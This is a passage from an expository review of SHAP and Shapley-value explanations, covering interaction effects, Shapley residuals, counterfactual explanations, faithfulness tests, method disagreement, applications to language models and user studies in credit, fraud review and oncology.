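Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" without such additions. That seems too strong when an applicant learns that an income of 46 thousand would have been enough. This fact is useful to the applicant, though it can fail their test because it reveals little about how the model treats everyone else. The researchers' definition suits an auditor, who wants to learn about the model as a whole.

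### How averaging hides interactions

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features that take part. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends this description as more intuitive than the usual formula. In the sickness score, fever alone adds 5 points and cough alone adds 5, but a patient with both has 2 points rather than 10, so the interaction is −8. Fever's Shapley value is its own 5 points plus half of the −8, which is +1.

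*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

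Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, describe a case in which the loss hides discrimination. An admissions model uses only gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, and admits anyone with a score above zero:

$$f(g, d) = g + d - 2gd$$

A woman ($g = 1$) who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the model rejects her. A man who applies to the same department scores 2 and is accepted. If the two features are independent and average zero in the background, Kernel SHAP gives both her gender and her department an attribution of 0. Her gender gets 0 because revealing it adds 1 point when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, and Kernel SHAP averages the two.

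### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting how much of each feature's effect the Shapley value fails to capture. They picture the coalitions of features as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. They label each edge with the change in the model's output when that feature is added.

To find the residual for fever, we keep the numbers on the edges where fever joins and set all the others to zero. We then look for a number at each corner so that the differences along the edges match these targets as closely as possible, in the least-squares sense. If fever adds the same amount to every coalition, a perfect match exists. If not, the mismatch is fever's Shapley residual:

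$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$$

Here $\nabla_i v$ is the list of targets, $v_i$ is the best set of corner numbers, and $\nabla v_i$ is the list of their differences.

For the sickness score, the best corner numbers are 0 for no symptoms, 3 for fever, 2 for cough and 1 for both. The number for both, 1, is fever's SHAP value.

| Edge | Target | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms to fever | 5 | 3 | 2 |
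| Cough to both | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| No symptoms to cough | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Fever to both | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The length of this residual, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is 4. For the model that adds one point per symptom, the length is 0 because that model is a plain sum. The two models have the same SHAP values but different residuals. In the admissions example, the attributions are zero, but each feature's residual has a length of 1. For any model with two features, the length is half the size of the interaction.

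Kumar and colleagues also define residuals for groups of features, which help to find out which features interact. They compare two models at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

Every feature gets a SHAP value of 1 in both models, but in $f_2$ raising $x_2$ changes the output twice as much as raising $x_1$ by the same amount. The residual is zero for $x_1$ and for the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$, but not for $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone, so these two features interact only with each other. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the same function to argue for giving interacting features a joint attribution. The pair then gets 2 and $x_1$ gets 1, but the reader still can't tell what changing only $x_2$ would do.

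Under the conditional rule, a residual can be large even if the model has no interactions. An example is the linear model $x_1 + 3x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\alpha$. At (1, 1), the SHAP values are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and each residual has length $2\alpha$. Here the residuals indicate that correlation has moved the SHAP values away from the model's coefficients.

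Computing an exact residual requires the model's output for every coalition. For twenty features, each residual is a list of more than 10 million numbers, one per edge. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) calls exact residuals "prohibitively expensive" for language models and uses an approximation based on pairs of features. The length of even an exact residual shows only how much is missing, not whether losing a symptom raises or lowers the score.

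### Adding interactions to the chart

A chart could instead include separate bars for interactions. For features $i$ and $j$, and a coalition $T$ that contains neither, the joint effect beyond the two separate effects is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such coalitions. Subtracting half of each pair's index from the SHAP values of both features in the pair makes the bars add up. The sickness score then has three bars: +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for the combination. The doctor can work out from these that a patient without the cough would score 5. For the model that adds one point per symptom, the bars are +1, +1 and 0.

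Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, give an example from California housing data. A model predicts a price of $454,000 for a home in San Francisco, and both latitude and longitude have positive SHAP values. When the explanation includes interactions, the positive effect of latitude disappears and the combination of latitude and longitude has a positive value. This makes sense because neither coordinate identifies San Francisco by itself. In another example, a language model rates a film review containing the words "never forgot" as positive, and much of the rating comes from the interaction between those two words.

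Stopping at pairs leaves out interactions of three or more features. Take the A, B, C example again, in which A adds 2 points, A and B together add 4 and C adds 1, with 3 extra points when all three are known. A chart limited to single features and pairs has to put those 3 points somewhere, and different indices do this differently:

| Index | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
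| Shapley interactions | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the output of 10. In the first row, B's own bar is negative, although revealing B never lowers the output. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this by keeping each single bar equal to what the feature adds by itself and sharing the 3 points equally among the pairs.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the usual Shapley axioms extend naturally to interactions but no longer single out one index. It proposes a third index, obtained by fitting a function with interaction terms to the coalitions' outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues object that this index's values depend on the highest order of interaction included, which makes it harder to relate a chart with pairs to one with triples.

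KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the Shapley interaction index by weighted regression, much as Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the regression gives the correct index for pairs of features. For larger groups, they rely on a conjecture that held in their numerical tests. In their experiments, the method was more accurate than earlier sampling methods.

Including interactions makes both the calculation and the chart larger. Computing an interaction index exactly still requires evaluating every coalition, though faster methods exist for tree-based models. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a full chart would have 210 bars, or 1,350 with triples. Kernel SHAP's default sample of 2,088 coalitions provides about 104 coalitions per attribution when there are twenty attributions, but only about ten when there are 210. An analyst could show only the largest interactions,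 but then the bars would no longer add up to the prediction.

### When a sum is enough

For a linear model, the chart leaves out nothing important, provided the reader also knows the applicant's values and the averages. The applicant earns 18 thousand less than average and has an income bar of −9, so each thousand is worth half a point. The applicant needs another 8 points to reach 60, which would take 16 thousand more in income. The bar for missed payments is −12, so closing two thirds of the gap between the applicant's missed payments and the average would also be enough.

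The next simplest case is a generalized additive model, a sum of one curve per feature. SHAP recovers these curves up to a constant. Günther and colleagues credit this result to Lundberg and Lee and to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). One chart gives only one point on each curve, which is why the three income models looked the same. Charts for many applicants give the other points. If people who earn 34 thousand have an income bar of −7, raising this applicant's income from 30 to 34 thousand would change the bar from −9 to −7 and add 2 points to the score.

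An analyst can also use such a collection of charts to look for interactions. In an additive model, with the same background data and no sampling error, everyone with the same income has the same income bar. If the income bars of people who earn 30 thousand range from −15 to +2, the effect of income depends on other features, and one person's bar doesn't reliably predict another's.

Many models are nearly additive. A SHAP value is a weighted average of what the feature adds to different coalitions, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those amounts. If income adds between −10 and −8 points to every coalition, hiding income from the full set changes the score by an amount within 2 points of what its SHAP value suggests. For fever in the sickness score, the amounts run from −3 to +5, too wide a range to be useful. The guarantee covers hiding a feature, which averages over background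 values, but not changing income to one particular figure.

### Asking what would change the decision

An applicant who wants to get the loan next time needs a counterfactual explanation. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, define it as the closest feasible input that gets a different decision:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

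Here $h$ is the decision, and the distance $d$ stands for the effort a change would take. With the linear income score, one such explanation is "the bank would have approved the loan if you earned 16 thousand more." Unlike the chart, this explanation depends on the cutoff.

The numerically closest input may still be useless as advice. The applicant can't become younger or erase last year's missed payments, so the search should allow only changes they could make. It should also change few features and avoid combinations that no real applicant has, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the same job. An input that scores exactly 60 could fall below the cutoff when the bank retrains its model, so a useful counterfactual should score somewhat higher.

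Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision is easy for a linear model and hard for a large neural network or tree ensemble. Early methods started from the applicant's input and followed the model's slope. Vidal and Ferry say these methods can produce far larger changes than necessary or miss a counterfactual that exists. They prefer exact optimization, which can prove that no smaller change would work and has done particularly well on tree ensembles. Vidal helped develop one of the exact methods. Exact methods require a mathematical description of the model, whereas Kernel SHAP only needs to run it.

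The answer also depends on how $d$ compares different kinds of effort. If the bank sets $d$ so that raising income by 16 thousand counts as less effort than adding two years of payment history, the search will return the income change, even if the applicant would find it easier to wait two years. The choice of $d$ matters less if the search returns several different options.

An applicant who wants to know why the score was low still needs the chart. The counterfactual "Earn 16 thousand more" doesn't show that missed payments lowered this applicant's score by 12 points compared with the average, while income lowered it by 9.

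## Whether the attributions are faithful to the model

People who call an explanation faithful can mean different things by it. Someone who says it of the bank's chart, with its bars of −12, −9 and +3, could be making any of these claims:

- The numbers match the exact Shapley values for the chosen value function.
- The numbers predict how the score will change when the inputs change.
- The numbers describe the steps by which the model arrives at the score.

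A SHAP value can be calculated exactly and still not show how changing the feature would affect the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. With only one feature, there is nothing to sample and no credit to divide. If $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is exactly +2. Raising or lowering $x$ from there would reduce the output, so the positive value is not a reason to raise it.

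Kernel SHAP can't support claims about the model's internal steps. Suppose a bank scores applications with one of two programs. One adds up points for each part of an application, and the other looks up the total in a table of all possible applications. Both give the same output for every input, so they have the same value function and the same SHAP values, and the attributions can't show which program the bank uses.

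Most tests of faithfulness address some version of the remaining claim, the one about changing the inputs. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior for a particular input. They point out that this definition leaves open which changes to make to the input, what result would count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine many results into one score.

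### The argument from the axioms

Many people rely on SHAP without testing it in this way, because of an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. A good attribution should satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.
2. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
3. So SHAP values are the right attributions.

The uniqueness claim is a theorem once someone has chosen the value function, but it depends on every axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes a rule that satisfies all of them except additivity: null players get zero, and all the other features share the total equally. On the bank's chart, each feature would get −6, including job tenure, which raised the score. Additivity rules out this equal split, which is useful when the model is a sum. But the paper objects that most models aren't sums, and that adding two games has no obvious meaning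 for them. It quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Defenders of SHAP can reasonably reply that they don't need additivity. Lundberg and Lee argued from consistency instead, and their version of the theorem is correct once symmetry is added. The equal-shares rule fails consistency. In the A, B, C example, it gives C a third of the 7 points, or 2.33. Without the interaction between A and B, the output is 3 and B is a null player, so C gets 1.5. C's attribution falls even though C adds exactly 1 point to every coalition in both models.

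But the reply doesn't make SHAP values more informative. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies its features, SHAP gives equal shares too.

The other axioms may not be desirable, because efficiency and symmetry together force SHAP to divide credit in ways people may not. Another example in the paper concerns a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People would rather explain the long wings by the temperature than by a mutation, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. For a long-winged beetle with one mutation, compared with a beetle that has neither and lives at a normal temperature, SHAP gives the temperature and the mutation half the credit each, because neither has any effect without the other. If the long-winged beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which is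 closer to how people would explain it.

Symmetry also depends on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the output is 2 when only A is known, 0 when only B is known, and 6 when both are known. A then gets 4 and B gets 2. If we add an exact copy of B to the list of features under the conditional rule, A's share rises to 4.67, and B and its copy get 0.67 each. The axioms hold for both lists and give no reason to prefer either one.

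Sarpong and Commey defend axioms for a different reason, which is that they help explain why methods disagree. An axiom is a precise statement about a method that holds for every model and dataset, so when two methods give different explanations, comparing their axioms can show what the disagreement is about. In their view, choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. This is a sensible reason to care about axioms, but it doesn't show that SHAP values are right. For a given $v$, SHAP values are the only attributions with certain properties. Predicting the effect of a change to the input isn't one of those properties, so it needs a separate test.

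### Removing features in order

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's output after each removal. The explanation scores better the faster the output falls. An insertion test starts with every feature hidden and adds them in the same order, so the explanation scores better the faster the output rises.

The A, B, C example is small enough to run both tests by hand. Its SHAP values of 4, 2 and 1 rank the features A, B, C. Revealing each feature by itself gives 2, 0 and 1, which ranks them A, C, B. Here are the outputs for the two rankings:

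| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2, 3, 7 | 4 |

SHAP's ranking, which puts B above C, does better than the reverse order on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test. When A is already present, adding B raises the output by the 4 points they produce together. Once A has been deleted, B contributes nothing, so deleting C lowers the output more.

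The same thing happens if the explanation is a short list of features. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the listed features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the listed features are removed, so higher is better. For a list of two features, A and B are better by sufficiency, with a loss of 1 point compared with 4 for A and C. But A and C are better by comprehensiveness, with a loss of 7 points compared with 6 for A and B. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

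The tests don't conflict like this for the bank's linear score, because under the marginal rule, hiding income changes the score by exactly the size of the income bar, whichever other features are hidden. The conflict comes from interactions between features, which also make a model hard to understand without an explanation.

### A test that SHAP always wins

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the features. Bars of 4, 2 and 1 do exactly as well as bars of 400, 2 and 1. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the sizes. It makes random changes to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much the output will fall each time, and averages the squared errors. When the changes consist of hiding a random set of features $H$, and the attributions are bars like SHAP's, this is

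$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_H\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in H}\phi_i - \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus H)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the A, B, C example, suppose the test hides one feature at random. The output falls by 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, while the SHAP values predict falls of 4, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 4, 4 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their mean, is 2.67. An explanation that lists 6, 4 and 1 has an infidelity of zero on this test. But if the test hides all three features at once, the output falls by 7. The SHAP values add up to exactly that, while the other explanation adds up to 11, which is 4 too many.

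Which explanation scores best on a faithfulness test depends on how the test changes the input. Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known methods are each the best possible explanation for some choice of changes. If the changes are tiny, the best explanation is the model's slope. If the test hides one feature at a time, the best explanation is the list of the resulting effects. If it hides sets of features drawn according to the Shapley kernel, the best explanation is the Shapley value.

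Let $S$ be the features that stay known when $H$ is hidden. Because the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the predicted fall is $v(N) - g(S)$, where $g$ is Kernel SHAP's linear function. The actual fall is $v(N) - v(S)$, so the error is $v(S) - g(S)$. Squaring it gives the same quantity that Kernel SHAP's regression minimizes, and the kernel gives $S$ and its complement $H$ the same weight. The test therefore repeats the regression, and a win can show only that the software solved the regression well.

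Even with different weights, a test can favor SHAP by hiding features in the same way. The two-copies example, $f = x_1$ with $x_2$ always equal to $x_1$, shows how. Its marginal SHAP values are 1 and 0, and its conditional ones are one half each. These are the infidelities when the test hides one of the two features at random:

| How the test fills in the hidden feature | Attributions 1 and 0 | Attributions ½ and ½ |
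|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional rule | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each set of attributions scores best when the test hides features by the same rule that was used to compute it. Analysts who compare explanations this way must first choose a rule for hiding features, and the score doesn't show whether they chose a good one.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) replaced random sets of features with baseline values, then measured the correlation between the model's outputs and the attributions of the replaced features. Shapley values from a weighted regression scored as the most faithful explanations on the smaller datasets. They may well deserve that rank, but the test resembles the regression so closely that they were likely to rank high from the start.

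More recently, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP on five risk datasets with two kinds of model, and no version was best on every measure. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few features tended to do better on insertion, while those whose attributions changed least when the input changed slightly tended to do better on deletion. A baseline of all zeros had the best deletion score, at 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a baseline of averages (lower is better). The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so this is weak evidence of a difference. If the deletion test itself removed features by setting them to zero, the zero baseline's score could also reflect that match rather than greater faithfulness.

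### Retraining and known answers

Deleting features can also create inputs unlike any in the data, and a model's output may fall for that reason alone. A procedure called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids this by training a new model without the features that an explanation ranks highest. A large drop in accuracy counts as evidence for the explanation. However, this no longer tests the original model. In the two-copies example, a model retrained without $x_1$ would use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so $x_1$ would look unimportant even though it is the only feature the original model uses.

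Researchers can also build a model or dataset for which they know the right answer, as in Frye and colleagues' test with simulated outliers and Lundberg and Lee's decision tree that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. Such tests are good for checking whether an explanation picks out the right features, but less useful for checking how it divides an interaction. In the A, B, C example, the model's definition shows that A and B together add 4 points, but not that A should get 2 of them. A benchmark that marks 4, 2 and 1 as correct assumes the Shapley value, so SHAP will do well on it. A method that works on simulated data may also fail on a bank's model, for which nobody knows the right answer.

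If no test of faithfulness is neutral, people need another basis for choosing one. Shanklin and colleagues suggest starting from what people will use the explanation for. They apply this to refusal notices in US consumer credit, which must state the principal reasons for a refusal. One US bank has proposed picking the reasons by their average Shapley contributions against a baseline, with a fixed number of reasons per notice. In their analysis, the setting justifies some of the choices built into this procedure and leaves others open. They think several tests can be legitimate because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which comparisons matter, and none of the tests above is neutral enough to refute this view.

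### When explanation methods disagree

An analyst might run several methods and see whether they agree, instead of testing one explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the methods gave different top features, ordered the features differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

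The researchers then measured how often this happens, using Kernel SHAP, LIME and four methods based on the model's slopes. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

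For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP can't explain this, because the researchers evaluated all 128 coalitions of features. The methods agreed somewhat more on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. Agreement was worse on a credit dataset with twenty features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. But on images, Kernel SHAP and LIME shared about 95% of their top regions.

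Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The slope of the bank's score with respect to income is the same for everyone, while the SHAP value depends on how far a person's income is from the average. The two can easily rank the features differently.

The data scientists had no agreed way to choose between explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, and when Kernel SHAP was one of the pair, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. Participants most often said they chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent, or because its explanation matched their intuition. The preference for SHAP therefore shows that its axioms are persuasive, but it isn't evidence that its attributions were faithful to the model.

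*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Analysts would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement is only limited evidence that the attributions are faithful. Two methods can agree because they share an assumption, such as the same baseline, and both can still be poor at predicting what the model does when its inputs change.

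### Language models

Someone using SHAP on a language model has to choose the features and the output to explain. The features can be the tokens of a prompt (words or pieces of words), whole concepts, or parts of the model's internal activity. The output can be the probability of a certain word, or whether the model gets a question right.

Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used Kernel SHAP to find out how adjectives in a prompt affect accuracy, with 100 common adjectives as the features. For each multiple-choice question, $v(S)$ was 1 if the model answered correctly when the prompt included the adjectives in $S$, and 0 otherwise. Leaving a word out of an instruction is simpler than hiding an applicant's income, because no substitute value is needed.

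The adjectives' effects were mostly tiny and depended on the surrounding wording. For gpt-4o-mini, "academic" had an average SHAP value of −0.006 in the original prompt and +0.009 when the instruction came at the end. The adjectives' rankings were also almost unrelated across models from different developers. That could reflect real differences between the models, but sampling error would also make the rankings look unrelated. Malmqvist sampled only 200 coalitions per question for 100 adjectives, while the SHAP library's default for that many features is 2,248.

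These numbers are also hard to apply to ordinary prompts. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so only a tenth of an adjective's value comes from prompts with fewer than ten other adjectives. A more direct way to find out what adding "academic" to a normal prompt does is to add it and ask the questions again.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, on film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize.

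The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from GPT-2's internal features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. Then they increased the activity of each feature and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". If the attributions were faithful to GPT-2, features with large SHAP values should have caused large shifts in the direction predicted by the signs of those values.

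Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the sizes of the SHAP values and the shifts was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak. For direction, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant. SHAP and two slope-based methods agreed with each other much more closely than SHAP agreed with the shifts, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network, so their agreement was a poor guide to what the features did in GPT-2.

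The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, at least for the linear classifier, because the researchers averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average, and over many sentences from the same source those differences average out to about zero. The sign of the averaged SHAP value therefore depends largely on which 100 background sentences the software happened to use. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the shifts was 0.410. SHAP values for single sentences correlated more strongly with direction than the averages did, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

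Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions against known answers by editing sentences and checking whether the attributions picked out the internal features the edit had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, a changed feature ranked above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, this fell to 52%, hardly better than chance.

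These experiments were a hard test for SHAP because the attributions explained a classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2. An explanation could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses the features differently. The study also covered only one layer of one model, and it used SHAP methods designed for linear models and neural networks, not Kernel SHAP. The results are good evidence against assuming that SHAP values for a classifier reveal how the underlying language model works, but much weaker evidence about how well Kernel SHAP explains a loan model.

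### What to use instead, or as well

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* argues for using simple models instead of explaining complicated ones. If the bank used a short table of points, the applicant could see how many points each thousand of income was worth, and nobody would need to test whether an explanation matched the model.

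The usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, is often weak for the kind of data a bank has, though it is hard to answer for language and images. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression was right 84% of the time on the COMPAS data, the same as the neural network. On the credit data it was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best model, a random forest. The credit test set had only 200 people, so these differences may be noise, but the results give a lender little reason to prefer the neural network.

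Other critics would keep the complicated model but replace SHAP with formal explanations, the sets of features that guarantee a decision or could change it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects every tool based on Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a measure of importance that respects logical relevance and should be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees. Formal explanations have the advantage of being either true or false of the model, but they are hard to prove for large models. The case for abandoning SHAP also depends partly on how often it fails, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research.

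A third group would keep using SHAP, but for stated purposes and with checks. Even *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* allows that SHAP values might help inform an investigation, though it doubts that they directly answer questions such as whether a model is biased. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist also fits this position. The checks matter most when the person providing the explanation has an interest in the result, because a model's owner can make such explanations hide the use of a feature.

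For a loan decision based on twenty features, a simple model seems the best option, because it removes the problem of unfaithful attributions with little apparent loss of accuracy. A bank that keeps a complicated model can still use SHAP to suggest which features to look at, then test them by changing their values and rerunning the model. For example, it can tell a refused applicant that an average income would have been enough to pass, which is a result that doesn't depend on the Shapley axioms.

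## What people learn from the explanations, and what the law asks for

Even an accurate explanation that answers the right question doesn't help an applicant or a loan officer who misreads it. Finding out how often people misread explanations takes experiments, and the results vary a good deal depending on what the explanation is compared with and whether the researchers measure people's opinions or their decisions.

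### How people share out credit

For their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee ran two small user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In one, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read a story about three men who were paid according to the best score among them, and divided the money between the men. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they won $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The first two split $4 because either could have earned it alone, and the first man gets the remaining dollar. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. The published comparison shows only the most common answer, so it's unclear how many people divided the credit differently.

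Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. Their participants knew the scoring rule before they divided the credit. The result is therefore evidence that many people find the Shapley split natural. It doesn't show that a chart of SHAP values can teach the rule to someone who doesn't know it.

Galinkin cites a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors, which found that even data scientists tended to misuse explanations from tools like SHAP and rely on them too much.

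### Eight versions of SHAP in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether SHAP charts help people make decisions. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, and the other two are at the University of Porto. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. One dataset came from real card payments, and the others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

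For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Most cases also came with an explanation, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". The attributions came from one of eight versions of SHAP, assigned at random. Participants decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. If there was an explanation, they also said whether it was clear or confusing.

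The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences in the cases and the participants. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, the comparison is with the average explanation. The 95% intervals in brackets follow from the published standard errors:

| How SHAP filled in hidden features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
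| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
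| Counterfactual inputs | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

No version of the explanation clearly improved accuracy, and none reliably saved time on the slowest cases. Median review times were between 0% and 16% longer than without an explanation. The intervals for accuracy are wide. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the marginal rule runs from 68% to 81% with one. The study therefore gives no evidence of a benefit, but it can't rule out a modest benefit for some versions or a substantial harm.

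According to the paper's summary, explanations consistently increased confidence. All eight ratios are above 1, but only four of their intervals exclude 1, one of them barely. With the conditional rule, someone who would otherwise have felt strongly confident half the time would feel so about 61% of the time. With the marginal rule, Kernel SHAP's default, the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

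Confidence also had little to do with the quality of the numbers. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers used a neural network that imitates Kernel SHAP. The two versions that raised confidence most, the conditional rule and the counterfactual version, were also the two of the eight for which the network least often picked the same top feature as Kernel SHAP (63% and 53% of the time, respectively).

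The usual offline measures of explanation quality also did not predict what people thought. The baseline of zeros had the best score on the deletion test of faithfulness but the worst rating for clarity. Participants tended to be confused by the version that used only rows with outputs in a chosen range, although it had the best insertion score and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, which many researchers expect to make a chart easier to read. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence.

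Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Their published results don't include how often participants agreed with the model, so the results are better evidence of overconfidence than of deference. Feedzai's involvement matters because its customers use such explanations, though a null result on accuracy doesn't obviously serve its commercial interests. The researchers released the review data, except the proprietary material, so others can check the analysis.

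### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*. They asked 20 cancer doctors to predict whether immunotherapy would keep lung cancer under control. Each doctor judged ten patients, first without help and then with a model's prediction and SHAP charts. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled cancer whom the doctors identified, rose from 72% to 87%.

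These gains can't be credited to SHAP, because no group saw the prediction without the charts. The physicians also judged every patient a second time, which might have helped by itself. And the treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. Judging by the reported figures, the physicians recognized only about a quarter of the patients whose cancer would progress, even with help.

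The physicians followed the model's advice 74.5% of the time when it was correct. When it was wrong, lung cancer experts followed it 72.2% of the time and other physicians 63.6%. If the charts had helped the experts tell good advice from bad, the gap between 74.5% and 72.2% should have been much larger.

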